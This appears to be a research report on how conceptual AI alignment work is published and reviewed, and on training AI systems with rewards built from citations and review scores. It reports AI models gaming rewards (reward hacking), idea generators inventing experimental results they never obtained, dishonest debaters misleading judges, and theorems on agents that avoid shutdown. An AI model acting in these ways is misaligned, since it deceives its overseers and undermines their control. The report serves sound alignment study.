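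To find out how much work never reaches a conference, a researcher could collect preprints and posts on a topic and look for each one among ICLR's submissions. NeurIPS and ICML keep most rejections private, so the researcher would have to ask whoever wrote the missing work whether they had submitted it there and, if not, why. Someone who expects reviewers to dislike a paper on AI control may put it on a blog or choose another subject, and the effect of expected rejection would then look like too few submissions or too few people working on the topic. Even a thorough search would miss some of this. Arb Research tries to include early-stage work but admits that it mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", the kind that someone can already write a paper about.

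## Tracing where conceptual alignment work is published and judged

Some of the best-known conceptual works on alignment never appeared at a conference, so counts of accepted papers omit them. Only two of the five works below appeared at a major ML conference.

| Work | First public version | Main content | Conference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" | Preprint, 2016 | Formal framework, proofs, small simulation | NeurIPS 2016 |
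| "AI Safety via Debate" | Preprint, 2018 | Proposed method, proof, small experiment | None |
| "Risks from Learned Optimization" | Preprint and forum posts, 2019 | Definitions and argument | None |
| "Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" | Preprint, 2019 | Definitions and theorems | NeurIPS 2021 |
| "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" | Online report, 2021 | Problem statement and counterexamples | None |

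### Whether a theorem or an experiment made the difference

"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning", by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, describes a game between a person and a robot. Both score points for satisfying the person's preferences, but only the person knows them, which gives the robot a reason to learn and the person a reason to teach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that someone who does a task as well as possible may teach the robot less than someone who picks demonstrations for their teaching value. A small simulation gave the same result.

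"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power", by Alexander Turner and colleagues, relies entirely on theorems about agents that always make the best choice for their goal. Suppose an agent that lets people switch it off always ends up with outcome A, while one that stays on can choose between B and C. If each outcome is equally likely to be best for the agent's goal, staying on is the better choice two times out of three. The theorems extend this reasoning to a large class of environments. They don't show that ordinary training produces such agents, since training rarely finds the best possible behavior.

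In "Risks from Learned Optimization", Evan Hubinger and colleagues argue that training could give a model a goal of its own. That goal might differ from the one its developers rewarded yet produce the same behavior throughout training, so nobody would notice the difference until the model faced a new situation. The paper has no experiments and no central theorem.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also has neither. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu wrote it at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. They imagine an AI system that guards a diamond. A thief tampers with the camera so that the screen still shows the diamond after it is gone. The system may have detected that the diamond is missing, and the problem is how to train it to report this rather than what a person watching the screen would believe. Christiano and colleagues propose a training method, look for a case where it would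 fail, then try to repair it. The center later invited outsiders to propose methods and paid $274,000 in prizes.

"AI Safety via Debate", by Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei, is an exception to the pattern in these four works, which might suggest that conferences favor papers with theorems. It has both a proof and an experiment, but it is still a preprint. The paper proposes that two AI systems argue in front of a human judge, and proves that in an idealized setting the judge could settle much harder questions this way than alone. In the experiment, two programs argued about a handwritten digit by revealing a few of its pixels to a simple classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59% to 89%.

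These five famous works can't show why some conceptual alignment research appears at conferences and some doesn't. Their authors may never have submitted the three that stayed outside conferences, and "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is roughly a hundred pages long, while NeurIPS now allows nine. A better test would be to collect every conceptual alignment preprint from one year, ask the authors whether they had submitted each one, and compare acceptance rates for works with a theorem, an experiment, both or neither.

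Experiments on the same problems did get into conferences. In "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning", which ICML accepted in 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on a video game in which a coin always lay at the far end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. It had learned to play well but to pursue the wrong goal, much as Hubinger and colleagues had feared. In 2023 ICLR accepted "Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision", in which Collin Burns and colleagues look inside a model for signs of whether a statement is true. Someone who read only conference papers would find these experiments but not the two documents that posed the problems.

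Citation counts also cover unpublished work, but they are hard to compare across these five. Citations of "Risks from Learned Optimization" may link to the preprint or a forum post, and databases that track journals and conferences can easily miss citations to online reports.

### Position paper tracks

ICML and NeurIPS each have a separate track for position papers. For 2026, ICML told reviewers to judge whether a paper states a clear position, supports it, shows that it matters, and is likely to start a constructive discussion. The other four criteria cover opposing views, practical next steps, clarity, and knowledge of earlier work. A paper needs evidence only "where appropriate", and reviewers don't have to agree with it. But the position must be falsifiable, and every paper needs a section called "Alternative Views" that responds to at least one credible opposing view.

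NeurIPS started its position paper track in 2025 and changed it considerably for 2026. It now puts more weight on how well authors argue their position and less on whether the paper will prompt discussion, and authors must explain why their paper belongs in the track (NeurIPS, 2026). Many people felt that the 2025 track was biased against technical subjects. The organizers reply that many of the technical papers they rejected only promoted the authors' own method, but they concede that the reviewers' expertise may have been too narrow. They are now recruiting reviewers from a pool shared with the other tracks.

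About 35% of the track's reviewers were unresponsive in 2025, which delayed decisions so much that some authors missed the deadline to submit elsewhere. The organizers want acceptance rates to be more consistent across NeurIPS tracks. Outsiders can't easily check whether they succeed, because the public records of rejected position papers are incomplete.

Safety papers have done well in ICML's track. dblp's *42nd ICML 2025* (2025) lists the award-winning paper on safety and the future of work among those chosen for a talk, along with one on what AI regulators can learn from social media. In 2026 the runner-up to Ball and Hackemann's paper on censorship argued that research on detecting deepfakes neglects the victims of fake sexual images. Many definitions of safety would cover the harm these images cause.

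*Announcing the ICML 2026 Awards* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the track's two chairs read the nominated papers separately and ranked them almost identically. This is only mild evidence that experts can judge arguments consistently, because there were just two chairs, they ran the same track, and others had already picked out these papers as the best.

These tracks suit some conceptual work much better than others. ICML sends technical research that doesn't argue for a position to its main track. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" could have argued that more researchers should study the problem it poses, but reviewers would then have judged that recommendation, whereas most of the report's value is in its analysis of why particular training methods fail.

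An AI researcher would face another obstacle at NeurIPS. In *AI-Generated Papers in the NeurIPS 2026 Position Paper Track*, the chairs require people to write substantially all of each paper and allow AI only for copy-editing and similar changes. They argue that AI-generated text is often slick but can stray from what the authors meant, and that relying heavily on it adds little to argumentative work.

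### The Alignment Journal

In 2026 a group of researchers announced a journal for foundational work on alignment. In *An alignment journal coming soon*, MacKinlay and Riedel (2026) say the journal is meant for work that needs closer review than a blog post gets but doesn't suit a machine learning conference, for example because it doesn't improve a score on a widely accepted benchmark.

The founders of the Alignment Journal find fault with every existing venue. They think machine learning conferences focus too much on short-term capabilities and rely on rushed, poorly motivated reviewers from a limited pool. Workshops are expensive to attend, filter papers poorly and offer no formal publication. Traditional journals are slow and often unfamiliar with alignment. Online forums are very fast, and a few popular posts get close scrutiny, but most posts get no thorough expert review.

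The people who hold this view are starting a competitor, and they offer little data for it. The missing reviews at NeurIPS support their complaint about motivation. But ICLR accepted half of its learning theory submissions in 2024, so a paper can succeed at a conference without a benchmark. Learning theorists, though, agree on what counts as a good proof. Alignment research draws on philosophy, game theory, machine learning and other fields, and the journal's organizers say it has few settled conventions about method. A conference may therefore struggle to find suitable reviewers even if nobody there is hostile to the work.

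The founders considered starting a conference but chose a journal because they wanted to publish year-round and recruit reviewers from neighboring fields. Conferences draw many of their reviewers from the people who submit papers. The founders also worried that deadlines make reviewers careless.

To get careful reviews quickly, the journal pays for them. The founders expected to offer roughly $500 to $2,000 per review and published a sample schedule:

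- $100, plus $20 for each page of the paper
- double that amount for an excellent review
- $100 for each week the review arrives before a four-week deadline
- $300 for writing the paper's "reviewer abstract"

Under this schedule, an ordinary review of a 20-page paper would earn $500, or $600 if it arrived a week early. An excellent review that arrived two weeks early would earn $1,200, or $1,500 if the reviewer also wrote the abstract. The founders think paying about $3,000 per paper is reasonable, since a typical American research paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce.

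The journal's founders also list ways paying reviewers could go wrong. Editors might favor their friends, and reviewers might quarrel over whose work was excellent. Many government employees and some foreign students can't accept the money, so the journal plans to let reviewers send it to charity. The founders admit this is a much weaker incentive.

A reviewer abstract is a short guide for potential readers, written by one of the paper's reviewers. It appears beside the authors' abstract and covers the paper's strengths, weaknesses and who would benefit from reading it. The authors don't have to endorse it, but they may withdraw the paper if they can't accept the wording.

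The founders tried both ideas on the proceedings of ODYSSEY, an alignment conference held in Berkeley in August 2025. It was the second conference in a series called ILIAD, whose first proceedings contained nine workshop papers, according to Proceedings of ILIAD (2025). Reviewers could earn $200 for a useful review, $400 for an excellent one and another $100 for the abstract. Papers averaged 2.5 reviews at about $300 each, so with the abstract, each paper cost about $850.

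In one of the ODYSSEY papers, Demski asks when an agent that follows updateless decision theory would want to rewrite itself to follow a different theory. An updateless agent follows the plan it would have chosen before it learned anything about its situation. In the reviewer abstract, Daniel Herrmann gives readers information that a bare acceptance would not. He explains that the theorems need strong assumptions and that readers who hope for surprising mathematics may find the proofs anticlimactic. He sees the paper's main value in clarifying concepts, especially that of a fair test for comparing decision theories.

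The trial produced little conflict between authors and reviewers over the abstracts. First reviews arrived promptly, but reviewers were slower to reply to authors after the conference. The founders couldn't separate the effects of the money and the conference's deadlines, and when they described the trial, they had not yet paid the reviewers or asked for their opinions of the scheme. So the trial shows that reviewers can write useful abstracts, but it offers almost no evidence that paying them improves reviews.

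### What the journal accepts

Before opening to everyone, the Alignment Journal published its scope and criteria. Each submission should make a claim whose significance "survives the deletion of any particular model, dataset, or benchmark". The claim could be a theorem, a formal framework or "a conceptual argument precise enough to be wrong". The journal welcomes experiments that test such a claim, as well as rigorous studies of misalignment in the most advanced AI systems. The editors also want more negative results, including failed attempts to formalize an idea, if the authors can explain the failure.

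Reviewers judge correctness, insight and value. To count as valuable, a paper should be the best thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now, not just something that might eventually be useful to someone.

The journal's editors commonly reject benchmark and dataset papers without review. They do the same with attacks and defenses that don't engage with theory, although attacks and defenses make up about a quarter of the safety papers at the main conferences. They would also reject an interpretability paper that only reports findings about a model's internals. The journal is unlikely for now to review work on the ethics, governance or social effects of AI, so it might well reject Ball and Hackemann's prize-winning paper. Even a conceptual paper's chances depend heavily on the venue.

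Eight senior editors, including Hadfield-Menell, make the decisions. Christiano and Irving are on the advisory board, which normally takes no part in judging papers. People who wrote three of the five works in the table therefore help guide the journal. Philanthropy funds the journal, with the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund covering the first year.

*The Alignment Journal* opened to all submissions in October 2026, with an announcement on the 22nd (MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues, 2026). At that point its homepage listed four papers under review and none published. Three are mathematical, and the fourth is a critical survey of methods for controlling superintelligent AI. None of the four had a full set of reviewers yet.

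One of the mathematical papers, "Delegating Authorization to Misaligned Agents", for example, makes a claim that doesn't depend on any particular model. It covers when a panel of AI reviewers can safely approve another AI system's actions even if no reviewer shares the user's goals. Suppose the user cares only about safety. Reviewer A values safety plus its developer's profit, and reviewer B values safety minus that profit. If an action changes safety by S and profit by P, A approves only if S + P is at least zero, and B approves only if S − P is at least zero. Adding the two conditions gives 2S ≥ 0, so an action that both approve can't reduce safety.

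The guarantee fails if one approval is enough. An action that lowers safety by 1 and raises profit by 2 would satisfy A, because −1 + 2 is positive. The paper's general theorem shows that a panel can ignore up to k objections and keep the guarantee exactly when the user's goals can still be built from the remaining reviewers' goals after any k reviewers are removed. The goals combine in roughly the way that A's and B's goals add up to safety.

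A reader can check this reasoning without running a model. But the proof can't show that the goals of real AI reviewers would balance one another in this way, and two reviewers from the same developer might well share a bias. The paper's experiments with existing models give more direct evidence on that question.

### The dispute over requiring experiments

Conceptual claims can be wrong for a long time without anyone noticing. Testing a method may show that it fails, but readers have to find the flaws in an argument, and few may have both the expertise and the time.

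The history of debate illustrates the danger. The 2018 proof assumed that the debaters played perfectly. In 2020 Beth Barnes and Christiano reported that when people tried debating, a dishonest debater could build an argument so complicated that the honest one could not find the mistake in it. The proof was correct, but its assumption had hidden a serious practical problem, which trials with people revealed without needing a benchmark.

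Reviewers also find some conceptual work very hard to judge. When a commenter asked whether the Alignment Journal would take speculative philosophy, an organizer replied that publishing in fields with less objective standards is risky for a new journal, and that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt it. But the organizer added that there was no point in starting a journal that excluded the work that mattered. AI reviewers may not help much, because in a trial at the AAAI conference, participants rated AI reviews above human ones for catching technical errors, but the AI was weak at judging novelty and significance.

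The opposing case is that a new problem often has no benchmark, and researchers can't build a good one until they understand the problem. Hubinger and colleagues published their paper three years before ICML accepted the coin experiment. Without the idea that a model could competently pursue the wrong goal, researchers might have seen the agent that ran past the coin as an ordinary failure in unfamiliar conditions. In *Three types of automated alignment work*, Cotton-Barratt (2026) says that designing benchmarks and other measures is often the hardest part of empirical alignment research. He groups this design work with conceptual work when he considers what AI could automate, because he can easily imagine AI systems automating the rest of empirical research without automating this part.

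Reviewers who demand experiments can also push researchers toward a question that is easier to score but matters less. Burns and colleagues had to score their method on questions whose answers people already knew. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is about cases in which people can't check the answer, and a method that works on known answers may not work there.

The evidence favors asking for some way to find mistakes, but not necessarily an experiment. Reviewers can check a proof, and they can attack a proposed training method with counterexamples, as Christiano and colleagues did to their own proposals. But claims about how people or existing AI systems behave need to be tested, however careful the reasoning. Debate needed both proof and experiment. After the trials with people exposed the problem, Irving and two colleagues designed a new version, "Prover-Estimator Debate", and proved in 2025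 that it avoids the problem under certain assumptions. Experiments are still needed to test whether those assumptions hold for real systems.

A separate journal may review this work more fairly, but a commenter on an earlier proposal, *The case for a journal of AI alignment*, warned that such a journal could isolate safety researchers from the rest of AI and do little for their academic careers, since narrow journals carry little prestige. The Alignment Journal also forbids publishing the same work at a conference, although it will consider substantial expansions of conference papers. If the journal attracts many of the best conceptual papers, the main conferences' records will contain even fewer such papers than they do now.

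## Building a reward from citations and review scores

Real reviews and citations arrive too slowly to reward an AI system directly. In one recent experiment, a model wrote about 32,000 research proposals during training, far more than the number of papers submitted to ICLR in 2026. Nobody could review them all, and citations would take years to accumulate. Researchers therefore use a reward model trained on old papers, whose reception they already know.

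Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, ran that experiment with a reward built from citations. They define a paper's potential impact as all the citations it can expect to receive:

I(p) = E[c₁(p)] + E[c₂(p)] + E[c₃(p)] + …

Here p is a paper, cₜ(p) is the number of new citations it receives in year t after publication, and E is the expected value. Nobody can observe the whole sum, so in practice they used the citations each paper had collected so far. Under this definition, a paper that prevented a serious accident but received few citations would have little impact.

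### Teaching a judge to predict citations

To reduce the effects of age and field on citation counts, Tong and colleagues paired papers published at about the same time in the same narrow subject category. They kept a pair only if the more-cited paper led by at least 8 citations and by at least 30% of its own total. A pair with 100 and 75 citations would be excluded, because the lead is only 25%. They built 720,341 pairs from 2.1 million arXiv papers. About 83% of the pairs came from physics and 10% from computer science.

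They then trained a language model, which they call the judge, to pick the more-cited paper in each pair. The judge reads both titles, abstracts and publication dates, writes out its reasoning, and answers A or B. For each pair it produces a group of G answers, o₁ to o_G, where G is 8. Each answer earns a reward:

rᵢ = 1 if ŷ(oᵢ) = y, and 0 otherwise

Here rᵢ is the reward for answer oᵢ, ŷ(oᵢ) is the paper that the answer picks, and y is the paper that really has more citations. The training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the rest of its group:

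Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) ÷ std(r)

Here mean(r) and std(r) are the average and standard deviation of the G rewards. Training makes answers with a positive Aᵢ more likely and answers with a negative Aᵢ less likely. If six of the eight answers are right, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so Aᵢ is +0.58 for each right answer and −1.73 for each wrong one. If all eight are right, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing from that pair. Two other terms limit the size of each update and penalize the model for drifting far from its original behavior.

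Even a simple right-or-wrong reward can lead to reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) describes training a model to predict which of two ideas would succeed. Early runs produced both reward hacking and incomplete reasoning, and the researchers responded by first training the model on examples of complete reasoning.

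Tong and colleagues tested their judge on pairs of papers it had not seen. They showed it each pair in both orders and counted the pair as correct only if the judge chose correctly both times, so random guessing would score 25%. The table gives results for the larger, 30-billion-parameter judge.

| What decided the better paper | Pairs | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Citations, main test | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
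| Citations, papers from 2025 | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Citations, biology preprints | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |
| Online attention | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| ICLR review scores | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |

OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking, which had no special training for the task, scored 81.6% on the main test. With 1,000 pairs, chance could easily produce the one-point gap between it and the judge. On the computer science pairs, which are the most relevant to AI safety, GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87.5% and the judge 83.5%. The percentages imply that there were about 250 of these pairs, so GPT-5.4 Thinking got only ten more right. Training on citations made a fairly small model about as good at this task as a much larger one.

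The main test used easier pairs than training did. The more-cited paper had to lead by at least 32 citations and by at least half of its own total. Neither set could include a pair with 15 and 10 citations, which might be typical in a small field.

The ICLR pairs were even easier. Tong and colleagues removed papers whose reviewers disagreed or lacked confidence, then kept only the top and bottom tenth of the rest by average score. The median gap between the two papers in a pair was 6.1 points on a ten-point scale. One pair matched a theoretical paper about neural networks, rated 10, with a paper about word lists for Amharic, rated 0. The 88.5% therefore shows that the judge can tell very good submissions from very bad ones, but it doesn't measure how well the judge would do on the many papers near the acceptance threshold.

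The results for 2025 papers are more impressive because they address the worry that the judge had learned in training which papers became famous. The judge was still 81.4% accurate on papers that appeared after its underlying model was released, so it was making real predictions. However, the citations were counted in July 2026, when all of these papers were less than a year old.

The judge's written reasoning suggests some of the cues it uses, though a model's stated reasons may differ from what determines its answer. In one example, it correctly predicted that Google's report on its Gemini 2.5 models would have more citations than a paper about a tool for extracting information from documents, and gave the report's "brand power" as a reason. Hiding the authors' names would not remove this cue, because the product's name is in the title. Such cues can't explain all of the judge's improvement,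 which persisted when Tong and colleagues matched papers by author or by topic.

### Using the judge to train an idea generator

Tong and colleagues trained a second language model to propose research. This generator reads the title and abstract of a highly cited paper from 2025, then writes a title and abstract for a follow-up. The follow-up may improve on the original method, apply it elsewhere or address an entirely new problem.

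For each of 4,000 starting papers, the generator wrote eight proposals. A smaller judge with 4 billion parameters compared every proposal with every other, which takes 28 comparisons, and picked the one it expected to receive more citations. The reward for a proposal is the share of its comparisons that it wins:

rᵢ = (1 ÷ (G − 1)) × Σ s(oᵢ, oⱼ), summed over every j other than i

oᵢ is the proposal being scored, oⱼ is another proposal in the group, and G is again 8. The term s(oᵢ, oⱼ) is 1 if the judge prefers oᵢ to oⱼ and 0 otherwise. A proposal that beats five of the other seven gets a reward of 5 ÷ 7, or 0.71. Training then normalizes the rewards within the group with the same formula for Aᵢ as before.

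Every comparison has one winner, so the rewards in a group always average one half. The best of eight poor proposals can therefore get the same reward as the best of eight excellent ones. Training moves the generator toward whatever the judge prefers, but a high reward is no evidence that a proposal is worth carrying out.

Comparing papers helps avoid the ties that can occur when a model scores each one separately. In *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, Huang and Zhou (2026) asked GPT-4o mini to score 232 ICLR submissions one at a time, and 87 of them tied for the highest score. If eight proposals tie, normalizing their scores leaves nothing to learn from. But comparing papers in pairs did not rank them more accurately. The correlation with human reviewers' scores was 0.41 for one method based on comparisons and 0.42 for separate scores.

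Three other language models, GPT-5.2, GLM-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, compared the trained generator's proposals with those of the untrained version. The trained generator won the majority vote for 81.5% of 200 starting papers, and for 83.0% of another 200 that appeared after the training period.

Most of this gain came from optimizing proposals for a language model's approval, not from the citation data. When Tong and colleagues used an ordinary language model with no citation training as the judge, the trained generator's proposals still beat the untrained version's 73.0% and 70.5% of the time. Training the judge on citations therefore added between 8.5 and 12.5 percentage points.

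The evaluation also closely resembled the reward. The three evaluators received the same prompt as the judge and had to predict which paper would have more citations. Their majority vote was right on 84.4% of pairs of real papers, but the proposals described research that nobody had done, so there were no citation counts to check those votes against.

### Proposals that nobody carried out

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that nobody carried out any of the generator's proposals, and they suggest that future work could implement some of them. Until someone does, their results show only that a generator can learn to write abstracts that language models predict will be cited, which is a much weaker achievement than learning to find good research.

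The format of the proposals makes this gap worse. The prompt asks for an abstract like that of a typical paper, so the generator writes as if the study were finished. In one example, it proposes rewarding a model for exploring answers it is unsure about, then reports that the method found more correct solutions in mathematics, coding and science, though no such experiment took place. The untrained generator also invented results, so training did not create this behavior. But a judge that reads only abstracts can't check whether the results exist.

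A generator could exploit this weakness. *Automatic Evaluation Metrics for Artificially Generated Scientific Research* (Hoepner, Eshuijs and colleagues, 2025) examined which words influenced a simpler model that predicts citations from titles and abstracts. Phrases that reported impressive results, such as a speedup over the best existing systems, consistently raised its predictions. If the judge has learned a similar pattern, the generator can raise its reward by promising better results. The agents in Welleck's experiment had already described work they never did, and this reward would not discourage them from doing so.

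Tong and colleagues also report no result for safety papers in the main text or appendices. They break down the judge's accuracy by broad field, with computer science as a single field. The judge could be much better or much worse at ranking alignment papers than its 83.5% accuracy on computer science papers suggests.

### Holding the research goal fixed

Kale, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026), in *Learning to Ideate for Scientific Impact*, criticize this method because its judge learns from papers with different goals. Such a judge may reward a popular topic or an impressive description of results instead of a good idea. To address this, they used a language model to split each of about 100,000 computer science papers into a research goal and an idea for reaching it, leaving out the results. They sorted the papers into five categories by citations per year, with the top category for papers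 that received 40 or more citations per year.

Half of the papers went into training and testing a reward model that predicts the category from the goal and the idea. It was right 48.0% of the time, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5 and about 20% for guessing, and 90.6% of its predictions were within one category of the truth. The predicted category, numbered from 0 to 4, then determined the reward for a generator:

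r = (ŷ ÷ (K − 1)) × r_max

Here r is the reward, ŷ is the predicted category, K is the number of categories, and r_max is the largest possible reward. Both K and r_max are 5, so each step up in category adds 1.25 to the reward.

The generator wrote four ideas at a time for the same goal. If the reward model adds a point to any idea with a fashionable goal, all four gain that point, and normalizing the rewards within the group removes it. The generator therefore can't raise its reward by choosing a fashionable goal, though it can still gain from a fashionable method.

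Three language models then judged whether each idea was impactful compared with the real paper's idea, but nobody tried these ideas either. The share rated impactful by majority vote rose from 30.7% before training to 51.7% after it. Ratings from all three models improved with training, but they differed greatly from one model to another. GPT-4.1 rated 81.8% of the trained generator's ideas impactful, while GPT-5.1 rated only 19.9% impactful.

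Removing results from the training data did not stop the generator from inventing them. In an example that Kale and colleagues present as a success, the trained generator's description of a system for detecting fake faces includes the claim that it achieves "state-of-the-art performance on two benchmark datasets". The untrained version's idea for the same goal includes no such claim. One example can't show that training made invented results more common, but counting them before and after training would be easy.

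### Training a reviewer on later citations

A citation reward can also train a model to review papers. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, wanted to find papers that conferences reject but researchers later cite heavily. They first trained a language model with 7 billion parameters to imitate human reviews, using data on 20,861 machine learning papers. They then applied GRPO to 5,567 accepted papers, with a reward for ratings that matched later citations:

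ĉ = min(10, c ÷ 5)

R = 10 − 1.8 × |r − ĉ| + B

Here c is the paper's citation count, ĉ is that count converted to a ten-point scale, r is the model's rating from 1 to 10, and R is the reward. The bonus B is 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the model rates it at least 7, and 0 otherwise. Rewards below 1 count as 1.

For a paper with 200 citations, ĉ is 10. A rating of 7 earns 10 − 5.4 + 4 = 8.6, while a rating of 6 earns only 2.8. For a paper with 9 citations, the median for the papers on AI bias discussed earlier, ĉ is 1.8. A rating of 2 earns 9.6, and a rating of 7 earns the minimum of 1. The model therefore learns to give a typical paper in that field a very low rating, even if the work is excellent. Rasool and colleagues acknowledge that the reward does not adjust for differences between fields.

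They tested the model, ReviewGuard, on papers that one venue had rejected and another later published. Among the 1,000 most cited, its ratings had a rank correlation of 0.776 with citations, where 1 would mean an identical ordering. The correlation was 0.492 for the original reviewers' scores and 0.681 for the model that only imitated reviews. On all 2,365 papers, ReviewGuard's correlation fell to 0.612. Among the most-cited 12% of these, ReviewGuard rated 10.2% (about 29 papers) at 7 or higher, while the human reviewers rated 1.8% (about 5) that high.

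This comparison is unfair to the human reviewers. The papers are in the test because a conference had rejected them, usually after low scores, so few could have had a human rating of 7. ReviewGuard also rated the 1,000 papers almost a point higher on average than the human reviewers did, which would put more of them above any fixed threshold even if ReviewGuard were no better at ranking them.

ReviewGuard also shows signs of hindsight. Its sample review of MMBench, a test for models that handle images and text, includes the claim that MMBench has "quickly become a de-facto standard benchmark". A reviewer reading the original submission could not have known that. The underlying language model's earlier training data probably included text about MMBench's success. Tong and colleagues guarded against this by testing on papers newer than their underlying model, but Rasool and colleagues report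 no such test.

Some of the published figures also conflict. For the 1,000 most-cited accepted papers, ReviewGuard's correlation is 0.776 in one table and 0.427 in another. Checking rejected papers for overlooked work is sensible, but these results are too inconsistent to show how well ReviewGuard does it.

Two of the rejected papers that Rasool and colleagues highlight are about safety or closely related to it. "Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries" had an average review score of 4.75 at ICLR 2024 and later received 1,037 citations. "Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering", which changes a model's behavior by altering its internal signals, averaged 5.0 at ICLR 2025 and received 255. A reward model trained on review scores would score both papers low, while one trained on citations would score them high.

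### How citations and review scores differ as labels

Cases like these two papers are common. Among accepted ICLR papers, Hoepner and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.148 between average review scores and citations per month (on a logarithmic scale). At NeurIPS it was about 0.09 to 0.10. If both measures follow roughly bell-shaped curves, the better-reviewed of two accepted ICLR papers will have more citations per month only about 55% of the time.

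The correlation between citations and review scores is low partly because accepted papers tend to have similar scores. Over a wider range of quality, the two labels rank papers more similarly, which is why a judge trained on citations could separate the best-reviewed ICLR papers from the worst. An AI researcher that produces obviously bad papers could learn from either label. Once its papers are good enough to be accepted, the choice of label matters much more, because the two often rank good papers differently.

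Review scores are also noisy. Huang and Zhou estimate that real differences between papers explain about 33% of the variation in individual scores at ICLR 2025, and 66% of the variation in papers' average scores, which usually combine about four reviews. A reward model trained on thousands of papers can average out much of this noise, but it would learn a preference that most reviewers share, such as a dislike of papers without experiments, as if it were part of quality.

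Reviewers and later readers also respond to different qualities. A reviewer can read the whole paper and lower the score for a flawed experiment or weak proof. In Hoepner and colleagues' data, the overall score was most closely related to reviewers' ratings of impact and clarity. Papers gain citations by being visible as well as by being used, which favors software, popular methods and reports on famous models.

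Neither label is a good measure of whether a paper changes the direction of research. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) compared ICLR review scores from 2017 to 2025 with a measure of later influence on the field's direction and found essentially no relationship. The paper suggests that reviewers select for rigor, immediate contribution and fit with the conference. But its measure of influence counts only citations between ICLR papers, so it misses any effect on work published elsewhere.

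Citations are easier to predict than review scores. Given the titles and abstracts of two ICLR papers, Hoepner and colleagues' model picked the more-cited one 64.8% of the time and the better-reviewed one 59.4%. This makes citations attractive to a developer who wants an accurate reward model. But an abstract shows a paper's topic and claims much better than it shows whether the work is sound, so a label that is easy to predict from abstracts may depend less on soundness.

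Review scores arrive within months, while citations take at least a year to become informative. Hoepner and colleagues left out papers less than a year old because early citation counts vary so much, and Kale and colleagues waited more than 14 months after the newest papers in their study appeared before counting citations. The reward therefore reflects what researchers valued in the past. Safety's share of accepted papers at the main ML conferences roughly doubled between 2024 and 2026, so a judge trained on papers up to 2024 would have learned from a period when safety had a much smaller audience.

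A one-year lag did little harm to Tong and colleagues' judge, which was as accurate on papers from 2025 as on older ones. Waiting longer would help identify important papers that attract few citations at first. But a developer who waited ten years for better labels would have a reward based on the tastes of a decade ago.

Review scores go out of date too, because conferences change how they score papers. Reviewers at ICLR 2026 could choose only 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, according to *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026). Since the same score can mean different things in different years, a developer should compare papers only with others from the same year.

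The two labels also cover different papers. A reward model trained on review scores would learn about rejected papers largely from ICLR. Citation data cover many more papers, including preprints that never went through review. Online reports such as "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" can be missing from both.

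## Predicting what the reward would teach about alignment problems

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains an AI system to do alignment research with paper acceptance, review scores or citations as its reward. Any account of what such a reward would teach is therefore an inference from related work.

The idea generator that Tong and colleagues trained comes closest, but it covers science in general and nobody carried out its proposals. *ProReviewer* (2026) describes a system trained partly on human review scores, but that system reviews papers and earns reward for scoring them close to the human average. In *EvoIdeator* (2026), Sauter, Zhao and colleagues trained a generator of research ideas using a reward based on a checklist.

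Other AI systems have done alignment research to raise a score that a program computes and that doesn't depend on recognition. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, nine agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem described earlier. A score of 1 meant that the strong model did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. A method tuned by people scored 0.23, and after five more days the agents reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000.

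### How popular topics gain an advantage

Tong and colleagues trained their judge on pairs of papers from the same arXiv subcategory. arXiv has 39 computer science subcategories but none for AI safety, so a paper on agent foundations may be paired with one on training chatbots, which has far more potential readers. Suppose one in 50 researchers on a topic cites a typical paper about it. A paper then gets 40 citations if its topic has 2,000 researchers and two if its topic has 100, even if both papers are equally useful to their readers.

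The rule that the more-cited paper must lead by at least eight citations adds to the problem, because a paper with seven or fewer can only appear as the loser. The papers on AI bias described earlier had a median of nine citations, which suggests that a large minority of them could never win a pair. Most pairs of a good and a bad paper on the same small topic will fail the rule, so the judge will get few such comparisons. When a paper on that topic does appear in a pair, it will usually lose to one on a bigger topic.

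Topic preference enters again through the generator's 4,000 highly cited starting papers. A random sample of 4,000 papers accepted by the three main ML conferences from 2019 to mid-2026 would include about 47 on interpretability and two on agent foundations. Choosing highly cited papers probably makes neglected topics even rarer. The prompt allows the generator to introduce a new problem, but the generator would have to produce a neglected problem on its own, and the judge would then have to prefer it.

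The judge's improvement persisted on pairs matched by topic, so the judge has learned more than which topics are popular. A reward from it would therefore teach some ability to distinguish between ideas, as well as a preference for certain topics.

### A worked example

Suppose the generator writes eight ideas for one prompt, four on interpretability and four on agent foundations. The judge picks the interpretability idea in 70% of mixed pairs and is equally likely to pick either idea when both are on the same topic. Each idea faces three others on its own topic and four on the other, so the expected win rates are:

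interpretability: (3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.7) ÷ 7 = 0.61

agent foundations: (3 × 0.5 + 4 × 0.3) ÷ 7 = 0.39

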